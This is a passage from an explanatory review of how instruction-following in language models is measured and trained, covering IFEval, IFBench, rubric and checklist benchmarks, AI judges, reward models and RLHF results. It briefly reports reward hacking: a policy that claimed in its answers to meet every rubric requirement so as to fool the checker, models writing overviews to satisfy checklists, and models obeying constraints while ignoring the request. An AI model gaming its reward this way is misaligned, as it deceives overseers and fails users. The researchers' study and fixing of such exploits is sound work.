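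*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared people's overall ratings of answers with separate judgments about specific kinds of error. The overall ratings reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Asking people directly about errors didn't fully solve the problem, because an assertive tone changed how many factual errors they thought they saw. An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is true therefore needs someone to check it, as Chiang and colleagues' experts did.

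A comparison can also hide that neither answer was acceptable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, leaves "both are bad" votes out of its ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied these votes in 1.26 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only models that had not changed during that time, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

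The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. The researchers suggest that voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below their personal standard, so a higher standard would produce more rejections without necessarily changing which answer is better.

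Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend persisted after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. The data contained no prompt text, so they had to rely on labels for difficulty, and a gradual shift toward harder requests within each label could still explain part of the rise in harshness.

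Across the whole site, they estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average model from May 2023, a lead of 220 Elo points. Yet users remained about as likely to reject both answers, with the share of "both are bad" votes going from 19.4% to 20.6%. Absolute verdicts can also mislead, because satisfaction may fall when users' standards rise, even if the answers are no worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by using unchanged models as a reference to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month.

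Users' actions after an answer are another kind of evidence. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. One signal originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Agents that got things right the first time received no credit, so in September Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. Corrections show more directly than votes whether users got what they asked for, but they still depend on the user noticing what went wrong.

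## How can compliance with stated instructions be checked directly?

An overall preference doesn't show whether a response kept to a word limit, so someone has to check the length directly. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, labelers answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it satisfied the constraint in its prompt.

A single question covered every constraint in the prompt, so the labels can't show which constraints a response missed. Labels were also scarce, so the researchers had to combine results from the three model sizes. Most of the other problems they asked about were too rare to show a significant difference between models. Yes-or-no questions work best when labelers can find the answer in the response itself. The researchers dropped an early question about whether a response was potentially harmful because labelers had to speculate about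 how a customer would use the text.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a model followed instructions. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, which fall into nine groups.

| Group | Example | What the program checks |
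|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer with at least 300 words | The number of words |
| Keywords | Do not use certain words | Whether any of them appears |
| Format | Use exactly four bullet points | The number of lines marked as bullets |
| Letter case | Write only in lowercase | Whether there are any capitals |
| Punctuation | Use no commas | Whether there are any commas |
| Start and end | Finish with an exact phrase | Whether the last words match |

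The researchers wrote each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request, such as to write an essay. Randomly chosen instructions can contradict each other, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also had a model reword the remaining prompts, since a tested model might do well only because it handled one phrasing well. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

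### One response, four scores

Even simple checks have awkward cases. Suppose a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The added asterisks make an exact match fail, although most people would say that the model followed the instruction.

IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. For the strict score, a program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it checks eight versions: the original, and the results of removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does. Removing the first line prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also hide real violations. If the limit is 100 words and the response has 104, ten of them in the first line, the shortened version has 94 words and passes. For this reason, Zhou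 and colleagues use the loose score only to supplement the strict one.

Scores also depend on whether one counts prompts or instructions. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description in lowercase, without commas and with at least 200 words, and the model might write 150 words in lowercase without commas. The response follows two of the three instructions, so it scores two thirds by instruction but zero by prompt, because a prompt counts as passed only if the response follows every instruction in it.

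| | By prompt, strict | By prompt, loose | By instruction, strict | By instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

A developer could truthfully report GPT-4's IFEval score as 77% or 85%, so scores from different sources are comparable only if they were counted the same way. The score by prompt matters more when a single mistake makes the output useless, for instance because another program has to read it.

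When a model fails a prompt, it usually breaks only one instruction. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 380 of the 541 prompts and followed 647 of the 834 instructions in them. The model broke 187 instructions across the 161 prompts it failed, so it broke only one in at least 135 of those prompts.

### Why IFEval wore out

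*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, at 95.0%. If that score is the share of prompts passed, the model failed about 27 prompts, and the margin of error is about 2 points either way, which is too wide to separate the best models.

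Part of this progress came from training for the test. IFEval's 25 instruction types are public, and developers commonly generate training data for instructions like these. To train Nemotron-4 340B, for example, NVIDIA combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A model trained this way may have learned 25 separate skills instead of a general ability to follow instructions.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, keeping only those that a short program could check. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. They added the constraints to 300 real user requests that had never been public, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. In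 a second version of the test, the model first answers the request normally, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. They are probably right, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the gap of more than 50 points reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Difficulty also varies a lot within each test. An earlier version of the same Tulu model passed 94% of IFEval's format checks but only 69% of its length checks. On IFBench, it passed 45% of the counting constraints but 7% of those about choosing and arranging words.

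Scores have risen quickly since then. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. These models are clearly much better at following IFBench's constraints than models from early 2025, but it is less clear how well they would follow new constraints. The 58 constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so developers can now train for IFBench as they did for IFEval.

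### Breaking an instruction into questions

No simple program can tell whether a letter has a respectful tone. For such requests, researchers divide the instruction into separate requirements and have a person or an AI judge check each one.

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) turns 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, each checking one requirement. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each labeled with a customer number, and then a two-sentence summary of all ten. It becomes eight questions, such as whether every review is one sentence long. If one review is longer but everything else is right, the response meets seven of the eight requirements. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets across the whole test.

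People also agree more when they answer separate questions. Qin and colleagues had three experts judge five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The experts' agreement about which of two models had done better was 0.28 with the ratings and 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts had already read every response once before they answered the questions, which may account for some of the improvement.

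*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models follow instructions as constraints accumulate. It starts with a simple request, such as to recommend five films, and adds one constraint at a time, up to five constraints. For example, the films must be Chinese, then they must also date from before 1990. A program checks tasks with a definite answer, and GPT-4 Turbo checks the rest.

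GPT-4 Turbo was also the best of the 13 models tested. It satisfied the constraint in 85% of requests with one constraint, but satisfied all five in only 62% of requests with five. The share of individual constraints it satisfied fell less, from 85% to 72%. If it had satisfied each of the five constraints independently 72% of the time, it would have satisfied all five in only about 20% of requests, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the responses.

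Jiang and colleagues also counted how many consecutive levels a model passed before its first failure, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 3.3. This measure is noisy because one unlucky response to an easy version can stop the count even when the model passes harder ones. After failing at one level, GPT-4 Turbo failed the harder versions only 42% of the time.

### Expert rubrics and longer conversations

All these tests put their instructions mainly in a single message, but users often set a rule early in a conversation and expect the model to remember it. Developers also give standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message.

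*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,645 prompts covering all three situations, written by experts hired through the data company Surge. Each prompt's writer also wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people then reviewed. One rubric, for a request about hiking trails, checks whether the model recommended 5–8 hikes, ordered them by duration and replaced two trails from its previous answer. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, assesses each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets every one.

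| Where the instructions are | Average number of criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one complex message | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Earlier in the conversation | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| In the system prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |

These scores date from late 2025. Prompts with more criteria are harder to pass, which may explain some of the difficulty with system prompts but can't explain the low scores in the second row, where the rubrics were the shortest. Models evidently had trouble following instructions throughout a conversation. All the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary requests because He and colleagues kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

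Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, wrote 273 conversations of up to ten turns that test four abilities:

- keeping to a rule from the first message, such as never to suggest films with a 15 or 18 age rating
- using facts that the user mentioned earlier
- returning to the right version of a document after several edits
- not abandoning a correct earlier answer when the user contradicts it

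The second ability matters when, for example, a user planning a dinner mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The last message doesn't mention nuts, but a recipe containing them would be a serious mistake.

AI models drafted the conversations and people edited them. This took 74 minutes per conversation, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 41%, and GPT-4o scored 13%. Here too the selection made the test harder, because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of the same six models had failed. Longer conversations were not noticeably harder than short ones. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest the difficulty came from working out which earlier details mattered.

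Researchers have since moved to longer tasks and longer lists of requirements. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tests 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming projects that continue over several turns. The models' performance fell substantially over the turns, and they had more trouble with instructions about how to do the work than with instructions about what the finished code had to do. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints that apply to only part of a response, and describes ComplexConstraints, a new test whose rubrics have 10 to 40 criteria.

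### How often are the AI judges wrong?

In three of these projects, the researchers measured how often their judge agreed with people. For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues instead report an F1 score, which penalizes both false positives and false negatives and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

| Test | AI judge | Checking separate requirements | Judging the response as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | GPT-4 | 89% | – |
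| FollowBench | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 67% |
| MultiChallenge | GPT-4o | 94% | 37% |
| AdvancedIF | o3-mini | F1 of 0.72 | – |

The MultiChallenge figures show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the question it is asked. When given the whole conversation and general criteria for passing, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 37% of responses, which is worse than random guessing between pass and fail. People had failed about 77% of the responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them that often. GPT-4o must have passed most of the responses that people failed.

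Agreement rose to 94% when the judge instead received one question written by a person, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. The person had already noticed that the allergy mattered, which was the hard part. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also left out conversations for which AI judges could not reliably answer even the prepared question.

FollowBench's judge agreed with experts most often, 88% of the time, when it was given the history of how the instruction had been built up, one constraint at a time. Without this history, agreement fell to 79%. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, so the best version of the judge was about as reliable as a person. The 67% in the table comes from asking the judge for a quality score out of 10 and counting anything above 5 as a pass. Another cutoff might have worked better, and all three of the judge's figures come from only 100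 responses. Still, the 21-point gap between this method and the best one is good evidence that a judge of overall quality often misses broken constraints.

AI judges can also cost less than human ones. Checking InFoBench's 50 sample instructions cost $1,416 with experts, $188 with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and $19 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers (89% against 84%).

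But an 11% error rate is large when the best models fail about that often. GPT-4 Turbo had the top score on InFoBench, 89.4%. If the judge wrongly rejected 11% of the requirements that a model had met, even a perfect model would score 89%. In practice, the judge also wrongly accepts some requirements that a model missed, so the score a perfect model would get is unknown.

A judge's errors matter even more when a response has to meet every criterion. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response has met, independently of each other. A perfect response would then pass a ten-item rubric about 60% of the time. Some of the failures on AdvancedIF are therefore probably due to the judge's errors. The judges in the table date from 2023 to early 2025, and current models would presumably make fewer mistakes.

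### What the checks leave out

A program can check compliance reliably because it checks very little of the response. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. Hardly anyone would set that limit for a question that takes one line to answer, and the program would pass any answer under the limit, even a wrong one. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of IFBench's constraints may also seem contrived, because many constraints that people really use are not easy to check.

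Rubrics can cover more natural requests, but they depend on who writes them. He et al. had the same person write the prompt and the rubric, so nobody had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But the writers were trying to make a model fail and avoided ambiguous requests, so their prompts are not a typical sample of what users want. The choice of criteria is also partly a matter of judgment. When He et al. trained a model on thousands of expert rubrics and had it write rubrics for other prompts, its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.79, so it still omitted some of their criteria or added others.

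An all-or-nothing rubric also treats every criterion as equally important. In the hiking example, a response with bold headings that should also have been italic and underlined fails just as completely as one that recommends hikes in the wrong part of the country.

None of these methods can check an expectation that nobody wrote down. Qin and colleagues say that InFoBench covers mainly explicit intentions and leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness. *Jais 2* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centered models, partly addresses this with a version of IFEval that gives a response zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows. MultiChallenge goes further by testing whether a model connects a new request with an earlier remark, such as the mention of an allergy, but the user still has to have made that remark. A rubric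 can cover other unstated wishes only if its author thinks of them.

### Do better-liked models follow instructions better?

Comparisons between these scores and preferences mostly use AI judges' preferences rather than people's. For example, Jiang and colleagues list FollowBench results beside AlpacaEval win rates for six models.

| Model | Constraint levels passed in a row | AlpacaEval win rate |
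|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.3 | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.9 | 86.3% |
| WizardLM 13B | 2.2 | 89.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.2 | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.1 | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | 71.4% |

The correlation is about 0.65, but this is a rough estimate because it is based on only six models. WizardLM and the largest Llama model are exceptions to the trend, as both beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on overall quality but were clearly worse at following constraints. The AlpacaEval scores used here are from before the benchmark corrected for length, so longer answers may have helped some models.

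Pyatkin and colleagues looked at individual responses instead. They had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the user's request with the constraint removed, and compared the ratings with the results of IFBench's checks. Among the four models they examined, the relationship was most positive for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and most negative for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which tended to satisfy the constraint but answer the rest of the request less well. Training a smaller Tulu model on such checks likewise raised its IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval score.

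## Do preference comparisons teach a model to obey exact instructions?

Comparisons can teach a model to keep to a word limit only if labelers' choices depend on whether responses meet the limit. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines in at most 100 words. One response has 95 words and is correct but dry. The other has 140 words and includes an analogy that makes the idea much clearer. If a labeler picks the second response, the preference data doesn't show whether they overlooked the extra words or decided that the analogy was worth them.

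Now suppose the reward model had already learned something about word limits and scored the short response 1 point higher. Because the labeler preferred the other response, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces this loss by raising the score of the response that broke the limit and lowering the score of the one that kept to it.

This can happen even if labelers care about the limit. If keeping to it adds 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale and the analogy adds 1.5, the long response leads by 0.5 points, and 62% of labelers choose it. Reinforcement learning amplifies the majority's choice. If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy keeps to the limit less than 1% of the time, although 38% of labelers preferred the response that did.

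A reward model could still learn the value of obedience from other pairs, in which only one response obeys and the two are otherwise about equally good. But such pairs become scarce as models improve. If a model satisfies a constraint 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs contain one response that obeys and one that doesn't. The labeler's choice in the other 82% gives no information about the constraint. About a quarter of InstructGPT's reward model prompts contained an explicit constraint, so if the model satisfied those constraints 90% of the time, fewer than 5% of all comparisons would be informative about a constraint.

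### Reward models often miss broken constraints

RewardBench 2 has a category that tests whether reward models detect broken constraints. Malik and colleagues took 160 requests and added a constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". For each request, they used programs to find one response that obeyed the constraint and three that did not. They also checked by hand that obeying it had not made the response worse in other ways. The reward model has to give the obedient response the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Unlike in the vaccine example, it doesn't have to weigh obedience against quality.

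The Skywork study by Liu and colleagues lists results for 20 reward models and AI judges, 18 of which scored between 37% and 55% on exact instructions. Some of these were right more than 90% of the time on safety but only about 40% on exact instructions. With 160 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the differences among most of these models mean little.

The two exceptions are Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter reward models, at 66% and 68%. Both learned from the project's 26 million filtered comparisons, and the better one also used rejected comparisons with their labels swapped. An earlier Skywork reward model of the same size, also built from Llama 3.1, had scored 42.5%. But the comparisons alone didn't solve the problem. Another reward model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million comparisons but built from Qwen3, scored only 49%, so the starting model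 evidently matters a great deal. Even the best reward model preferred a response that broke the constraint about a third of the time.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests the same ability more broadly. Its 842 instructions include many that depend on earlier turns of a conversation or on a system prompt.

### What preference training added to Tulu 3

Training reports with scores for each stage show how much preference data helps in practice. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result. The table combines that paper's scores for the largest model with Pyatkin and colleagues' scores for the smallest. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

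| After this stage | IFEval, 8B | IFBench, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | IFEval, 405B | AlpacaEval, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| Preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 49.8 |
| Training on checked results | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 51.4 |

Preference training improved obedience to exact instructions, but it improved general appeal much more. The small model's AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled, while its IFBench score rose by less than 5 points.

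Tulu 3's preference data includes a set devoted to precise instructions, which probably produced part of the improvement in obedience. Lambert explains one way to build such comparisons, using a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer has a model write the poem twice, once with the constraint in the prompt and once without it. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and both go into the dataset with the full request. Nobody has to judge which poem is better, so the choice can't reflect a labeler's taste instead of the constraint.

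### Rewards from checking programs

Training can also use the result of a program's check directly as the reward. The policy writes several responses to a request, a program checks each one, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. This works only if the policy already succeeds some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval, including Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The share of prompts they passed at least once in 64 attempts was over 20% higher than the share they passed in a single attempt, so training had successes to reinforce.

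Pyatkin and colleagues compared training on direct rewards with training on preference pairs, using the same requests and checking programs for both. To build the pairs, they collected responses from five models and matched a response that met every constraint with one that did not. This gave 31,751 pairs with no labeling errors or differences of taste. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model either on these pairs with direct preference optimization or on direct rewards with GRPO.

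| Starting point | Training signal | IFEval (strict) | IFBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Comparisons | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Direct reward | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After preference training | Comparisons | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After preference training | Direct reward | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Training with direct rewards led to IFEval scores 9 or 10 points higher than training on preference comparisons. One likely reason is that hard requests rarely produced a usable pair. The five models met every constraint in 6–26% of their responses, and only 2% of these successes were on requests with five constraints. Direct rewards also had the advantage of training the policy on its own responses, while the comparisons used other models' responses. Comparing the policy's own responses might have narrowed the gap.

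The advantage was much smaller on IFBench, whose constraints did not appear in the training data. The final difference of 1.3 points is about four prompts out of 300.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained their main model on more varied constraints, combining IFEval's 25 types with 29 new ones and putting several in each request. This raised the preference-trained Tulu model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Success rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about choosing and arranging words, but only from 45% to 53% on constraints about counting.

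The model also followed practiced constraints less well when the numbers in them came from a different range than in training. In one experiment, the training requests set limits such as a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the matching test requests set a maximum of between 1 and 20. Scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

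### Obeying the letter of the instruction

The training that raised the model's IFBench score to 44.6 also cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. In an evaluation using GPT-4.1, its responses also answered the basic requests less well.

In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model was given a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The request also required at least 972 words, several unrelated words such as "shoulder" and "interview", and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and never mentioned the flowers. A program that checks only the constraints would find few violations in this response.

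Some requests make this conflict unavoidable. A one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will probably be poor. IFBench excludes such requests, but a model can still put too much weight on the constraint.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also received this training straight after pretraining, with no supervised fine-tuning or preference data. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, higher on IFBench than the Tulu model, but won only 1.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. A model can evidently become good at obeying constraints and still be a very poor general assistant.

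### Comparisons decided by a checklist

When no program can check a requirement, training can use an AI judge's answers to separate questions about a response. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses these answers to decide which of two responses is preferred.

The researchers began with 130,000 requests from real conversations and had small models write responses of varying quality to each. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways a response could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and weighted each question by importance. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained then wrote two responses to each request, and the large model scored both from 0 to 100 on every question. Where a program could check the answer exactly, its result also counted toward the score. The response with the higher weighted average was used as the preferred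 one.

The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question and trained on them with direct preference optimization. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same model on pairs labeled in different ways. One set was labeled by an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which had scored 40% on RewardBench 2's exact-instruction category, and another by the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

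| What decided the comparisons | IFEval (strict, by prompt) | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The last two rows used the same judge, so its knowledge can't explain the difference between them. The checklist made it check each requirement. In one case, the user wanted a short greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. When it had to answer whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it scored them about 95 and 0.

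Training with the Skywork reward model produced the most appealing answers but made the policy worse on strict IFEval and FollowBench. On IFEval's loose score, which ignores bold text and extra opening or closing lines, the policy improved slightly, from 75.0 to 75.8. This suggests that the policy mainly learned to add formatting or introductory remarks that broke otherwise satisfied constraints. The reward model was much better than the checklist at predicting preferences on the original RewardBench, but that did not make it better for training the policy to follow constraints.

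Checklists improved scores on every test, but the gain on strict IFEval was only 0.1 points, equivalent to less than one prompt. They helped more with FollowBench's content constraints, where the share of requests with every constraint met rose from 60% to 66%. Using the Skywork reward model instead lowered that share to 53%.

The main drawback was the amount of computation. The researchers averaged 25 scores from the judge for each question, which took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with about 3 hours for the training itself. Using five scores took 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistently on FollowBench.

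Checklists also introduced a new exploit. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

### Rewards from rubrics

For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues used rubrics directly as rewards instead of turning them into comparisons. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to write a rubric for each training request, and another, using experts' judgments, to check responses against the rubric. Training raised the checker's agreement with experts from a poor F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

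The policy, also Llama 4 Maverick, earned a reward only if its response met every criterion. Its score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on instructions in the system prompt. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%, so a developer using only that test would have missed the improvement. Its MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, a difference of about eight of the test's 273 conversations, which is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

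Partial credit worked less well overall than an all-or-nothing reward. When He and colleagues rewarded the share of criteria that a response met, the AdvancedIF score reached only 53.6%. A response that meets nine of ten criteria already scores 0.9 this way, so fixing the last mistake adds only 0.1. The all-or-nothing reward also matches how AdvancedIF is scored, which may have favored it. On instructions from earlier in a conversation, partial credit did better, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

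In early runs, the policy also learned to mislead the checker into passing its responses by claiming in them that they met all the requirements. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response contain no odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that its last sentence be complete. They report that this fully solved the problem. However, they did not test the final model on general chat, so they can't tell whether making it more obedient also made people like its answers less.

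### Combining preferences with checks

One possible remedy for answers that follow instructions but are otherwise poor is to reward both obedience and quality. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data. For a request with one constraint, a response that broke the constraint earned 0. A response that obeyed it earned 2 if the reward model scored it above a typical response, and 0.5 if not.

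The combined run brought the AlpacaEval win rate back up to 31.6%, close to the 33.5% from before the constraint training. But IFBench fell to 30, so the model kept less than a quarter of the gain that the checking programs alone had produced. IFEval held up better, at 86.1. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run in the paper, so shorter training may account for some of the loss.

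NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* mostly separates the two kinds of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons, and then through reinforcement learning with checking programs. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model that can either answer at once or reason first.

| After this stage | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
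|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 21.2 | 70.0 |
| RLHF | 50.1 | 24.5 | 90.1 |
| Training on checkable instructions | 90.4 | 40.5 | 88.0 |

RLHF greatly improved the model's ratings from Arena-Hard's AI judge but caused it to fail about 110 more of IFEval's 541 prompts. A second 8-billion-parameter model, which always reasons before answering, had an equally large drop on IFEval. The researchers mainly attribute the drops to overlap between the prompts used in RLHF and those in IFEval. They also say the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict constraints.

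Preference training raised Tulu 3's IFEval score, so this damage is not inevitable. Tulu's preference data included comparisons about precise instructions, and direct preference optimization has an implicit KL penalty. NVIDIA used no KL penalty, so its policy could move further from its earlier behavior in pursuit of a higher reward model score. Neither project tested whether these differences explain the opposite results.

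The next stage more than reversed the loss on IFEval and lowered the Arena-Hard score by only 2 points. In early experiments, NVIDIA's researchers used only the checking program as the reward, and the quality of the answers fell, since even a bad summary can keep to a word limit. For the model in the table, they solved this by training on checkable instructions only in the mode where the model answers without reasoning first. They suspect that a model that has already been through RLHF is less likely to write poor answers in this mode. The training also improved how well the model followed instructions when it did reason first.

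The model that always reasons needed a combined reward. A response that fails the check earns 0, and one that passes earns

$$r = 1 + \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *z* is how far the reward model's score lies above or below the average for responses to the same prompt, in standard deviations. An obedient response therefore earns between 1 and 2, and no amount of charm can make up for a broken constraint. With this reward, IFEval rose from 45.5 to 83.3 and IFBench from 23.9 to 42.1, while Arena-Hard fell from 89.9 to 86.3. This is a better balance than Pyatkin and colleagues achieved, perhaps because NVIDIA's reward model was nine times as large.

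The results were also much worse when the researchers put the instruction training before RLHF. With RLHF first, the gains survived later training in mathematics and programming, and the model in the table finished with 90.2 on IFEval and 87.9 on Arena-Hard. But the instruction training had used the same types of constraint as IFEval. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar types, the finished model scored 40.8, so it failed more often than it succeeded.

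## What goes wrong when labelers prefer answers that do not serve the user?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used human choices to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, and each of the main models learned from 60,000 such choices. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts.

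Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, 89% and 97% of the time. The researchers disagreed, because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and could quickly see when a summary copied its source.

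Copying did make the summaries more accurate. In a check of 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the policy's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model that had learned by imitating human-written summaries. So the labelers were rewarding something users want, but the policy achieved it through a shortcut that ignored most of what makes a summary useful.

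### Why more labels don't help

A careless click is a random error, and other people's labels usually outweigh it. An error is systematic when most labelers make the same one. The table shows how often a majority vote favors the worse of two answers, depending on how many labelers prefer it.

| Labels for the pair | If 40% prefer the worse answer | If 60% prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
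| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

In the last column, an accurate reward model scores the worse answer 0.41 points higher. With 100 labels, the typical error in estimating this gap is 0.20 points, so the reward model could still rank the answers correctly by luck. With 10,000 labels, the typical error is 0.02 points, which is too small for that to happen, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the labelers' mistake.

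This problem arises even when the reward model predicts labelers' preferences correctly, unlike overoptimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer. A 60–40 split in labelers' preferences looks the same whichever answer is better, so a developer can't detect the problem without judging quality in some other way.

### Longer answers

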